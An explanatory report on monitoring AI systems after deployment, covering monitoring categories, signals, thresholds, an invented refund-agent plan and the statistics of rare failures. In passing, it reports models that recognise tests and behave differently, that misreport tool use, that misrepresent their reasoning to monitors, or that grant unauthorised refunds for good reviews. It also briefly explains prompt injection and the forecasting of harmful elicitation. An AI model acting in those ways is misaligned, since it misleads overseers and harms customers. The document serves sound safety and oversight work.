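# Monitoring AI systems after deployment: anomaly detection, safety re-evaluation and staged rollout

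## What monitoring after deployment means and why release tests are not enough

Post-deployment monitoring is the measurement of an AI system after people start using it. Developers need it because systems that pass their tests still fail in use, sometimes for weeks before anyone finds the cause. On 26 March 2026, the AI company Anthropic changed its programming assistant, Claude Code, so that a session left idle for over an hour would drop its older reasoning once, to save time. A bug made the assistant drop it again at every later turn, which made it forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April. According to its report *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the change had passed human and automated code review, several kinds of software test and use by the company's own staff.

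### What counts as monitoring

The broadest official definition comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose staff held three workshops on the subject in 2025 and reviewed 87 papers. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) defines monitoring as any type of measurement, continuous or not, and post-deployment as the period after a system enters "at least partial working operation". On a natural reading, that period includes a trial with one per cent of users, or the use of a coding agent by the developer's employees alone. Monitoring therefore includes tracking error rates, rerunning a safety test, collecting complaints and watching people work with the system. Rao and colleagues sort such activities into six categories. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes the purpose of monitoring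 as comparing what happens in the world with the risk analysis done before release, and spotting risks that the analysis missed.

Evaluation before release differs from monitoring after deployment in that developers run it under controlled conditions, on inputs they chose. The boundary between the two is not sharp, and *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) treats them as a continuum.

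Auditing is harder to separate from monitoring. Workshop participants asked NIST what the difference was, and Rao and colleagues list the question as open. Timing does not distinguish the two, because *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) uses "auditing" almost as a synonym for evaluation after deployment, while *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* classes compliance audits as evaluation before deployment. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) offers a more workable division, in which monitoring reveals unexpected behaviour and failing safeguards, and auditing lets people, including outsiders, reconstruct and examine decisions and incidents. Monitoring therefore produces records, and an audit examines both the records and what people did about them, so a company could monitor well and still fail an audit because nobody acted on the alerts.

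Rao and colleagues also exclude measurements of society at large, such as how fast people adopt AI or how it affects the economy. For example, monitoring covers how often a chatbot gives wrong medical advice, but not whether a country's health has improved since chatbots arrived.

Monitoring is older than AI. Factories have long sampled goods from the line to catch a process going wrong, and *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) compares monitoring medical AI to routine quality control of imaging equipment. By 2008, software engineers were developing DevOps, which builds automated checks into the whole life of a program. MLOps later did the same for machine learning. Rao and colleagues think these tools cover only a small part of what more advanced AI systems need.

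### The basic vocabulary

A model is a set of weights, the numbers that training produced. The system is everything between those weights and the user: the system prompt (standing instructions that the operator places before each conversation), the routing that assigns each request to a server, the tools the model can call, such as web search, and the filters that block dangerous requests or answers. Any of these can fail while the weights stay the same. On 16 April 2026, Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's system prompt that capped the length of answers. Weeks of internal testing had found no loss in performance, but a broader set of evaluations later found a 3% drop on one of them, and Anthropic removed the line four days after adding it. Customers who used the same models through the company's programming interface were not affected. In August 2025, a routing fault sent some requests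 to servers configured for a different purpose, and the evaluations described in Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* did not detect the resulting drop in quality.

People can be parts of a system too. On 12 January 2026 a driverless Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was loading children. It sent a remote worker in Michigan a prompt asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out. Nobody was hit, according to a preliminary account by the NTSB, the US transport accident investigator (*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers*, 2026). A test of the driving software alone might well have scored the stop as a success.

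To notice that a system has got worse, someone needs a baseline, which is a record of its normal behaviour. Baselines are easy to neglect because nobody needs one until something goes wrong, and by then it may be too late to build it. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) warns that facts about exposure, failures and operating conditions may be impossible to recover if nobody collected them from the start.

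A ground truth label is the correct verdict on a single case, such as a biopsy result that settles whether a scan showed cancer. Test sets come with these labels, but most live traffic does not, and the labels that do arrive are often late and expensive. Developers of language models therefore often use a grader, a second language model instructed to judge whether an output shows a given failure. Graders make errors, so a failure rate based on their verdicts is an estimate.

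Prevalence is the share of all interactions in which a failure occurs. A low overall prevalence can hide a much higher rate in one group of interactions. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the company's chatbot, ChatGPT, began mentioning goblins often. One optional personality setting, "Nerdy", produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, which is roughly 78 times as many mentions per response as outside the setting. The goblins were harmless, but a harmful failure can be concentrated in the same way in one language or one group of patients.

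A monitor can flag a harmless interaction (a false alarm, or Type I error) or miss a real failure (a Type II error). A monitor that flags only 1% of harmless conversations still raises about 10,000 false alarms per million conversations. If real failures are rare, its precision will be low, meaning that only a small share of its alerts are real failures. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) argues that medical monitoring should carry explicit guarantees on both kinds of error. However, the paper cites a review in which only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had any plan for surveillance after deployment.

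Distribution shift means that the inputs have changed, or that the correct answers to them have. A hospital that buys a new scanner changes the inputs. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026), a study of failures in ChatGPT conversations, includes an example of the second kind. A user who had just felt a strong earthquake asked where its epicentre was, an ordinary question whose correct answer had changed that day. The assistant relied on outdated sources, described a different earthquake, and held to its answer when the user objected.

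### The argument for monitoring

The 2026 International AI Safety Report, a survey by more than a hundred experts, found that current evaluation techniques often fail to predict how systems perform in the real world, as cited in *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*. The case for monitoring, which has three premises and a conclusion, explains why.

1. Tests sample few of the inputs a system will receive.
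2. Test conditions differ from the conditions of use.
3. The system and its users change after release.
4. So some failures will appear only in use.

Release tests cover few of the inputs a chatbot may receive, because users can type anything. The same input can produce different outputs on different occasions, so even a prompt that the testers tried is not fully tested. Developers also bias the tests by writing them for failures they have already seen or imagined, which makes the results a poor guide to everything else, as OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) acknowledges.

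*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, by Bean, Payne and colleagues, measured the gap between how language models perform in tests and in use. The researchers gave ten medical scenarios to three models and to 1,298 people in the UK, some of whom could use one of the models. Working alone, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, which was worse than a control group that used its usual methods, mostly internet search. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out needed information. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two thirds to three quarters of conversations, but users often did not include it in their final answer. Scores on medical exam questions were largely uncorrelated with these results, and tests with language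 models playing the patients predicted them only weakly.

The models in that experiment (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are old by now, and newer ones may be better at drawing out what a patient forgets to mention. The study shows that tests without users mislead, but it does not show that only monitoring can correct this. Bean and colleagues recommend testing with real users before release, which would be a better release test.

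Models can also often detect that they are being tested. When asked to classify conversations, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 labelled traditional evaluations as tests almost 100% of the time and real traffic as tests 5.4% of the time. Some models can behave differently when tested, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release for the experts' survey.

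The best response to these problems is to test models under realistic conditions. OpenAI takes recent conversations with an existing model, removes the last answer, has the unreleased model answer instead, and uses graders to count the failures. GPT-5.2 labelled this replayed traffic as a test 5.1% of the time, about as often as it did real traffic. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tried the method on about 1.3 million conversations. Where the rate of a failure changed by half or more between models, replay correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 comparable cases, compared with 7 of 13 for prompts chosen because they had caused problems before. The predicted rates were typically off by a factor of 1.5.

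That is an improvement on older release tests, and it leaves fewer failures that only use can reveal, but some remain. The method cannot be expected to measure behaviour rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. Its worst forecast for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator and presents the step as a web search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, but the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute the error mostly to imperfect imitation of the live environment, which better engineering might fix. But they found the error only by measuring live traffic after release, and the replayed conversations came from an earlier deployment, so even the strongest alternative to monitoring depends on monitoring data.

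The Claude Code episodes show that a system can change after release, since engineers edited prompts and settings on a live product. The evidence that users change is weaker than one might expect. Williams and colleagues separated the error caused by shifting conversations from the error caused by the environment, and found that with a perfect environment their largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. People's habits had not changed much between one model and the next. However, the data covered ordinary ChatGPT use and left out business accounts, file attachments and coding agents, and a model with new abilities could change what people ask for much more.

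Saying that a failure appears "only in use" can mean that no test could have found it, or merely that no test did. Most known cases are of the second kind. In one of Sheahan's examples, a user made an ambiguous request for a spreadsheet macro to delete selected data. The assistant supplied code that deleted entire rows without a backup, and the user discovered the mistake after running it and losing the data. A tester could have written a test for that case, but not for every case like it. In practice, the weaker claim that no test found the failure is enough to justify monitoring. It doesn't establish that monitoring will notice the failure, though. The bug in Claude Code was live for two weeks before anyone identified it.

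### Harm that cannot be undone

The most serious objection to monitoring is that it detects failures only after they have happened, which is too late if a single failure can do permanent damage. Suppose a system has N interactions a day, a failure has prevalence p, the operator needs T days to find and fix it, and each occurrence does harm h. The expected harm before the fix is N × p × T × h. With a million interactions a day and a prevalence of one in 100,000, ten failures occur daily, so cutting the time to a fix from fifteen days to two cuts the total from 150 failures to 20. That is a large gain if the failures are wrong answers that users can correct, but it helps very little if one occurrence is a catastrophe.

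Defenders of monitoring can answer that milder incidents often precede disasters. The school bus case partly supports this. The Austin school district reported that Waymo cars had repeatedly passed school buses, a federal regulator opened an inquiry in October 2025, and in December Waymo announced a recall to update the software of 3,067 cars. No crash was needed to prompt these steps. The warning came in time, but acting on it did not end the problem, as a car passed a bus on 12 January and another report followed two days later.

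Some failures also leave nobody able to act. Once a developer publishes a model's weights for download, it cannot recall the copies. A participant in the NIST workshops described such models as "harder to monitor and impossible to retract". *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out more generally that detection achieves little unless the warning reaches someone with the power to intervene. It also suggests enforced permissions and automatic containment, which can stop a harmful action even if nobody foresaw that particular action. For example, an agent without permission to delete a database cannot delete it, even if the agent malfunctions.

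The objection is therefore right that operators should not rely on monitoring for rare, sudden and permanent harm. There they have to rely mainly on testing before release and hard limits on what the system can do. Monitoring suits failures that recur, that do limited or reparable damage each time, that leave a measurable trace, and that the operator can still correct. Most of the failures described above fit that description.

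Within that range, the main defences address different parts of the problem. Safety re-evaluation reruns safety tests on a released system to find failures that someone has already described. Anomaly detection checks for unexpected departures from the baseline, including ones nobody wrote a test for. Staged rollout gives a new version to a small group first, which keeps N low while evidence is collected. User feedback covers problems that the metrics miss. In the Claude Code case, Anthropic's own use and evaluations did not at first reproduce the problems, and the company says that users' reports and reproducible examples allowed it to find and fix them.

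## What a monitoring programme should cover

A measurement that catches one kind of failure often misses another, so a monitoring programme needs several measurements. The six categories that Rao and colleagues at NIST propose make a useful checklist because each comes with a question a team can ask about its own system. The signals in the last column are illustrations and do not come from NIST.

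| Category | Question | Example of a signal |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | Share of sampled answers that staff mark correct |
| Operations | Does it maintain consistent service across its infrastructure? | Model calls per completed task |
| Human factors | Is it transparent to people and of high quality? | Share of customers who return with the same problem within a week |
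| Security | Is it secure against attacks and misuse? | Messages sent to addresses outside an approved list |
| Compliance | Does it follow the relevant laws and rules? | Share of conversations that open with a notice that the customer is talking to an AI |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Number of organisations reporting the same fault in the same week |

### What each category catches

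Functionality monitoring checks whether a system does what its owners want. According to Virtuwise's *The Quiet Catastrophe*, which summarises a CNBC report, a drinks manufacturer produced too many cans because its AI system failed to recognise holiday labels. The other categories of monitoring would probably have missed this problem, since the account includes no outage, attacker or broken law.

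Operational monitoring covers servers, speed and cost. For example, an agent might start running the same database search five times for every request. Its answers would stay correct and customers would notice nothing, but the company would pay for five searches instead of one.

Monitoring should also cover human factors, because service can be cheap and fast but still bad. In May 2025 the chief executive of Klarna, a payments company, said that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" in how it organised customer service, and that quality had suffered (Fortune, 2025). A chart of cost per conversation would have shown the savings but not the decline in quality.

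Security failures can go unnoticed when the customer is satisfied. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in something the system will read, such as an email. The system might then forward a customer's file to a stranger while answering the customer's question correctly.

A monitoring programme should cover legal compliance. *When your agent promises something that is not true* (Vonk, 2026) describes an EU rule, in force since 2 August 2026, that requires companies to make clear when people are dealing with an AI system. If a website redesign removes a chatbot's AI notice, the chatbot will work as well as before and few customers will complain, but the company will be breaking the law.

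Large-scale impacts are the hardest to measure, and participants in NIST's workshops asked how to define "impact". One example is what insurers call accumulation risk, where a shared model causes losses at many firms at once (PYMNTS, *Is the Enterprise Insurance Market Agentic AI's Hidden Ceiling?*, 2026). A fault that costs each of a thousand firms $500 might not trigger an alert at any of them, although the total loss is $500,000.

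The categories overlap, as Rao and colleagues acknowledge, but it matters little which one a failure is assigned to as long as somebody measures it. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer who had booked after a death in the family that he could apply for a discount afterwards, and a tribunal held the airline responsible. This was a functional failure with a legal consequence. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) describes courts, regulators and insurers making businesses pay for invented answers like this.

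### How NIST arrived at the categories

NIST staff drafted the categories from 23 papers and also asked three language models to sort the papers' abstracts. They then held workshops with 33 federal employees, 26 invited outside experts and a larger group of 157, which included model developers, companies that use AI, testers and academics. About 200 of the participants came from outside government. Members of the large group proposed their own categories before they saw the draft, which makes it less likely that they simply approved it. Two reviewers then sorted the workshop notes. The set of papers had grown to 87, and staff tagged excerpts from them in the same way.

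The resulting counts measure how much attention each category gets. Operations and compliance got less than the others, probably for different reasons. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, November 2026), a literature review, found that operational performance is among the properties that monitoring tools and methods track most often. People may say little about it because they already know how to measure it. Compliance was among the properties tracked least, which looks more like neglect. Participants told NIST that many organisations do not check whether users break their terms of service, and that they struggle to keep up with changing rules.

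Human factors also made up a larger share of practitioners' comments at the workshop than of the literature, and security a smaller share. Participants wanted to know, for instance, whether a system's users were children or doctors, because that changes the stakes. Rao and colleagues think the difference could mean that human factors are underexplored. A likely reason is that researchers can attack a model in a laboratory and count how often they succeed, but need access to a product and its users to study how people use it. A company that designed its monitoring from published research alone would therefore risk paying too little attention to its users.

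### Where to take the signals

Within any category, a team can measure five things: the inputs, the outputs, the reasoning and tool calls in between, the infrastructure, and what happens to users afterwards.

Input signals arrive early and take little effort to collect, but they are ambiguous. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a website that predicts which customers will leave. Recorded visits from younger users suddenly drop. If a marketing campaign aimed at older shoppers has skewed the traffic, the engineers can wait. If a competitor's sale has drawn younger users away, the model needs retraining. If a change in the data format has corrupted the records, someone has to repair the pipeline. The alert is identical in all three cases, so engineers need other evidence, such as the marketing calendar and the error logs, to tell them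 apart.

Outputs are closer to the failure itself, but someone has to judge them. An agent's final answer is not enough, because the agent can reach a correct answer through an unsafe action, or report success after finishing half the task. Its tool calls show what it did, and its written reasoning may show why. The reasoning is weaker evidence, because a model that recognises it is being monitored might misrepresent its intentions, which Rao and colleagues list as a barrier to security monitoring.

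Infrastructure signals, such as uptime (the share of time that a service is available) and the error rate, are almost no help in judging whether answers are right or safe. A server's success code means only that it processed the request and sent a reply, so an agent can refund the wrong customer and the server will still return that code. Error rates count crashes, timeouts and malformed replies, but not fluent false answers. Engineers on a panel covered by InfoQ's *AI in Production* (2026) named such silent failures among the problems of running AI agents.

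User outcomes, such as whether a customer's problem was resolved, are the closest measure of what the operator cares about. But they are slow to arrive, and they can change for reasons unrelated to the AI system. For example, complaints may rise because deliveries are late.

Since each point has its own weakness, a good programme combines them. Naveed and colleagues, who divide systems into five similar layers, found that none of their 94 sources monitored all five and only eight monitored four. Most focused on the path from input to output. This makes faults hard to trace, because a bad answer may originate in the data, the model, a tool or a server. Naveed and colleagues suggest giving each request an identifier that follows it through every layer. An engineer could then trace a customer's complaint back to the model version, documents and tool calls behind it.

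### What each technique can establish

The same review gives the best recent picture of how practitioners detect problems. It covers 37 academic sources and 57 others, mostly tool websites and preprints, and includes only approaches that practitioners built or used. Its counts still reflect what people publish, which is not quite what companies do, and many of the publishers are selling a product.

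Monitoring programmes mostly use four techniques. The simplest is a threshold check, which detects when a metric crosses a set limit. Whether a crossing matters depends on how well the limit was chosen.

Rule checks can show without further inference that an agent has broken a policy. For example, if the policy caps refunds at $100 and an agent issues one for $140, the agent has broken it. However, these checks cover only the rules that someone thought to write down.

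Distance measures compare recent data with a baseline. They can show that the inputs or outputs have changed, but not whether the system has become worse. The most damaging change is often in the relation between inputs and correct answers. Only two of the 94 sources monitor for this, because detecting it usually requires ground truth labels.

The fourth technique, common for language models, is the grader, which can assess tone, relevance or safety in far more conversations than a human team could read. However, Naveed and colleagues found little evidence of how well graders agree with people across different models and subjects. They recommend that people check a sample of cases, including ones the monitor did not flag, because otherwise nobody learns what the monitor misses.

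There is little evidence that these monitoring methods and tools work in practice. Of the 78 sources that present one, 45 offer no formal evaluation, 24 report tests offline or under controlled conditions, and nine report tests in live use. The shortage is worst for generative AI, where 33 of the 50 sources are tool websites. Buyers should therefore test a tool on faults they already know about, and not take the vendor's number of customers as evidence that it works.

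### From signal to monitor

To monitor a signal, such as the number of refunds an agent issues each day, a team needs a baseline, a threshold for how large a departure calls for action, an owner who has to act, and a response agreed in advance. Participants in NIST's workshops pointed to gaps in all four. They asked whether teams had established baselines, called for "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review, and asked who can act on a finding. One said it was unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected".

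Thresholds often rest on one engineer's judgement. Leest and colleagues mention rules such as an alert when the share of premium accounts changes by more than ten per cent. Engineers may record such rules only in chat messages or private notes, so when the engineer who set the threshold leaves, the team may not know why it was ten per cent. If a threshold is too low, the team gets so many false alarms that people stop reading them.

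The team also has to break the figures down by user group and by task. Suppose 5% of customers write in Spanish, and the share of their answers that are wrong rises from 2% to 12% while everyone else's stays at 2%. The overall rate rises only to 2.5%, which is easy to mistake for noise.

Agreeing on a response in advance saves time during an incident. Otherwise, whoever sees the alert on a Saturday night must first find out who is allowed to switch the agent off. Naveed and colleagues found that published methods give much less support for responding to problems than for detecting them. The automated responses they found mainly blocked an output or retrained a model, and neither helps if the cause is a wrong sentence in the agent's instructions. Thirty of their sources describe unclear responsibilities or missing skills as an obstacle to monitoring.

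### A plan for an agent that issues refunds

In an invented example, a retailer's customer-service agent handles 20,000 conversations a week and issues 2,000 refunds, worth $40 on average. It can refund up to $100 without approval. A real team would take its baselines from its human staff and a trial period. Unauthorised refunds are a real danger, and Virtuwise also mentions a customer-service system that granted them to get positive reviews.

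One row of the plan comes from a new legal duty in California. From 1 January 2027, businesses there must try to connect chatbot customers to a person within 15 minutes or call them back, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026).

| Signal | Baseline | Threshold | Frequency | Owner | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds that break policy, in a random sample of 200 that staff check | 2 | 6 | Weekly | Refunds manager | Require staff approval for all refunds until someone finds the cause |
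| Value of refunds per 1,000 conversations | $4,000 | 30% above or below | Daily | Refunds manager | If above, cut the agent's limit to $20; if below, review refused claims |
| Refund attempts that the payment system blocks | 5 a day | 15 a day, or 3 from one customer | Continuous | Security engineer | Suspend refunds to the accounts involved and read the conversations |
| Answers that contradict the refund policy, according to a grader | 0.5% | 1.5% in any language with at least 1,000 conversations | Weekly | Support quality lead | Correct the agent's instructions and write to misinformed customers |
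| Customers who return with the same problem within seven days | 12% | 15% overall, or 20% in any large customer group | Weekly | Head of customer service | Send that type of case to staff |
| Requests for a person that lead to neither a connection within 15 minutes nor a callback | 0, by law | 1 | Daily | Compliance officer | Call the customer and add staff to the shift |
| Model calls per conversation | 6 | 12 | Hourly | On-call engineer | Return to the previous version |
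| Fault notices from the model's supplier or its other customers | None open | Any that concerns tool use | On arrival | Supplier manager | Rerun the refund tests the same day |

The plan has no row for customer ratings because an agent that gives money away to please reviewers would score well on them. A team that relied on ratings would mistake the failure for an improvement. Workshop participants raised this general problem with NIST as Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to stop being reliable once people use it as a target. The staff who check refunds against the policy are harder to mislead because the agent gains nothing from pleasing them. The second row works in both directions because an agent that refused every claim would pass the policy check.

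How often each check runs depends on how fast harm accumulates. An attacker who finds a way to trick the agent could repeat the trick many times in an hour, so the checks in the security row run continuously. Repeat contacts take a week to appear, so checking them every hour would add nothing.

Naveed and colleagues recommend that a team review its monitoring baselines and thresholds whenever it changes the model, the prompt, the tools or the policy. For example, if the retailer extends its refund period from 30 days to 60, the value of refunds will rise for a good reason. They also recommend testing monitors on past incidents or planted faults before relying on them. The retailer could add ten improper refunds to a week's sample and count how many its staff find.

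Even if the staff find every improper refund in their sample, its size limits what they can detect. If the true error rate stays at 1%, a threshold of six in 200 produces a false alarm about once in 60 weeks. If the rate jumps to 5%, the first weekly check will catch it about 94% of the time. But if the rate doubles to 2%, the count reaches six in only about one week in five. A fault that affects one refund in 10,000 would appear in the sample about once a year, too rarely to trigger an alarm.

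## Why rare and edge-case failures escape testing

A fault that affects one refund in 10,000 can be a rare failure or an edge-case failure. In a rare failure, the agent makes the mistake about once in 10,000 refunds, whoever the customer is and whatever they ask. An edge-case failure is frequent, but only in unusual conditions or for a small group. For example, one refund in 1,000 might go to a customer who paid with a foreign gift card, and the agent might get one in ten of those refunds wrong.

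Edge-case failures and rare failures call for different searches. A tester who checks 100 foreign gift card refunds will find about ten mistakes, whereas 100 refunds picked at random will almost certainly contain none. A rare failure is no more likely to appear in one set of 100 refunds than in another, so the tester can only check more refunds.

A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so a failure can also be rare among its answers to a single prompt. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested five fairly small open models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, always choosing the most likely next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random sampling, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of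 the requests.

### What a clean test result shows

Suppose a system fails each test independently with probability p. It passes one test with probability 1 − p, and all n tests with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which is called the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons who had not yet seen a disastrous complication, provided they had data on more than 30 patients.

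By this rule, 10,000 tests without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate as high as 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a service that handles 100 million messages a day could produce 30,000 failures a day. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million tests without a failure. Even a system with a true rate of one in ten million has about a 26% chance of failing at least one of those tests. The same arithmetic limits what a developer can learn from the small group that first receives a new version.

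Public safety tests are far smaller than this, and too small to reliably detect rare failures. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) examines eight of them, the largest of which has 2,100 prompts. A clean result on AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, only rules out failure rates above about one in 174. A model that fails once in 1,000 prompts would pass the whole set 59% of the time. The tests are still good enough for common failures, because ruling out a failure rate of 1% takes only 299 clean prompts, and seven of the eight test sets have that many.

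The rule also applies within subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains for drug trials that break down side effects by age or sex. If only 100 of the 10,000 clean tests were in Spanish, the failure rate for Spanish speakers could still be 3%.

### When tests are not independent draws from real use

The derivation assumes the tests are independent and come from the same mix of inputs as real use, but usually neither is true.

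Test writers often produce many prompts from a few templates, and a model that handles one version of a template will probably handle the others. If each template yields m prompts whose results have correlation ρ, n prompts are equivalent to only about n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent tests. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, 10,000 prompts are equivalent to about 2,900 independent tests, and the upper bound on the failure rate after a run with no failures rises from 3 per 10,000 to roughly 10 per 10,000. Kaur warns that this correction is an approximation, but any positive correlation makes such a run less informative.

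What developers count also matters. According to Kaur, Anthropic's report on Claude 2 stated that 4 of 328 test prompts had led to a response more harmful than a standard refusal. The company had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, but did not report how many were harmful. Readers therefore can't work out the share of responses that were harmful, which is the rate that matters to users.

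Matching the mix of inputs seen in real use is the harder problem. Kaur compared AdvBench and a similar test set, HarmBench, with 9,089 real chatbot queries and found that the test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. This gap is partly deliberate, because the test sets imitate attackers rather than ordinary users. The test prompts may be closer to real attacks, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of attacks to check them against.

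A clean test result puts no limit on the failure rate in use unless there is some reason to think that the test prompts resemble real ones. A model that fails on every message in Welsh can pass any test written in English. Replaying real conversations before release, as Williams and colleagues do, removes most of this problem, but sample size still limits which failures can be detected. Their threshold for detecting a new kind of misbehaviour was about 0.003%, or 3,000 messages a day in a service that handles 100 million a day.

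### Forecasting failures from near misses

Some passes are much closer to failure than others, but a pass or fail verdict doesn't record how close each one came. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used these differences to forecast failures that a test set is too small to contain.

The elicitation probability of a query is the probability that the model's answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. If the model refuses a query 999 times out of 1,000 and shows the behaviour once, the elicitation probability is 0.1%. An ordinary test would almost always record that query as a pass, just like a query that never produces the behaviour.

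A query's elicitation probability is the chance that the model responds to it with the failure being tested for. Much of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, and a larger deployment will contain queries with even higher ones. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that one query in n exceeds. Q(n) serves as a forecast of the highest elicitation probability among n queries. A test set of 1,000 queries is enough to estimate Q(100) and, more roughly, Q(1,000), but it is far too small to estimate Q(100,000) directly.

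To reach it, Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with events such as record floods, holds that under fairly general conditions the largest values in a sample follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the one called Gumbel, in which the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls along a straight line:

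ln(1/n) = aψ + b

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend the line to larger n. They expect this pattern partly by analogy with how models improve during training, so the case for it depends mainly on whether the forecasts come true.

Suppose that among 1,000 test queries, the riskiest has an elicitation probability p of 1% and the tenth riskiest has 0.1%. A developer who asked each query once would probably see no failure. One query in 100 has a probability of at least 0.1% (−ln p = 6.9), and one in 1,000 has at least 1% (−ln p = 4.6), so −ln p falls by a third with each tenfold increase in the number of queries. If that trend continues, the riskiest of 10,000 queries would have a probability of 4.6% (−ln p = 3.1), and the riskiest of 100,000 would have about 13% (−ln p = 2.0).

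The same line gives the probability that at least one of n answers will show the behaviour. This is 1 minus the product of (1 − p) over all n queries, where p is each query's probability of producing the behaviour. It can be high even if each query is unlikely to produce it. With 100,000 queries that each have a one in 100,000 chance of failure, the probability of at least one failure is 63%.

In the main experiment, a language model wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. The researchers used the Gumbel method on samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50,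 so some of the misses must have been very large. A simpler method, which fitted a normal distribution to all the scores, was off by a factor of about 250 on average. It also underestimated the risk, which is the dangerous kind of error, 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the Gumbel method.

To save computation, those forecasts mostly predicted the probability of one fixed harmful sentence. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled many answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those containing a key piece of dangerous information. The forecasts were off by 17 percentage points on average. They also tried the method on 100,000 system prompts that might lead a model to pick power-seeking or similar answers to multiple-choice questions. The average error was 5 points, but it rose to 14 when no prompt in the test set had yet made the bad answer more likely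 than the alternative, which is when a developer would most need a forecast.

All of this assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution and differ only in number. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers adapt and that people find new uses for a model. They also simulated their deployments, which were at most a thousand times larger than the test set.

Later work showed how much the forecasts depend on the test set. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) applied the method to real user prompts marked as toxic, and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its response with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models tested. In one of the worse cases, a forecast from 250 prompts to 2,050 was too low by a factor of about 60.

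Schwarzer and Niekum's explanation involves the difference between rare failures and edge cases. The forecast line covers only the kinds of query in the test set, so it cannot account for a dangerous kind that the set lacks. In one of their experiments, a model had to keep a password secret, and 0.32% of the prompts were specially optimised attacks. A test set of 44 prompts usually contained none of these, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. They retrained the model to make the forecast more accurate, which cut the squared error about 60-fold. However, the retraining used a large set of prompts that included the attacks, so it would not help with a kind of attack nobody had collected.

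Angell and colleagues tested a related forecast on 7,725 rewordings of harmful requests, and it performed well. But they split the rewordings at random between test and deployment, so nearly every request would have appeared in both. The experiment therefore hardly tested whether the method can handle new requests, only whether it can handle more queries.

### How an average hides an edge case

Once a system is in use, edge cases do appear in the traffic, but the average can still hide them, as in the earlier example of customers who write in Spanish. The smaller the group, the harder its failures are to see. If 1% of conversations come from one group, and its failure rate rises from 2% to 20% after an update, the overall failure rate rises by only 0.18 percentage points, assuming the rate for everyone else stays the same.

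| | Share of traffic | Failure rate before | Failure rate after | Failures per million before | Failures per million after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small group | 1% | 2% | 20% | 200 | 2,000 |
| Everyone else | 99% | 2% | 2% | 19,800 | 19,800 |
| All users | 100% | 2.00% | 2.18% | 20,000 | 21,800 |

Failures in the group have increased tenfold, but the overall failure rate has risen by only 0.18 percentage points. If staff check 1,000 random conversations, they should expect 22 failures instead of 20. That count typically varies by about four through chance, and only about ten of the conversations will come from the group.

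Stratified sampling solves this if the team knows which group to look at. The team divides the traffic into groups (strata), draws a random sample from each, and weights each group's failure rate by its share of traffic. With 500 conversations from the small group and 500 from everyone else, the number of failures found in the group rises from about 10 to about 100, too many to mistake for noise. The overall estimate remains unbiased because the group's result still counts for only 1% of it, but it is less precise because half as many conversations now represent the other 99% of traffic.

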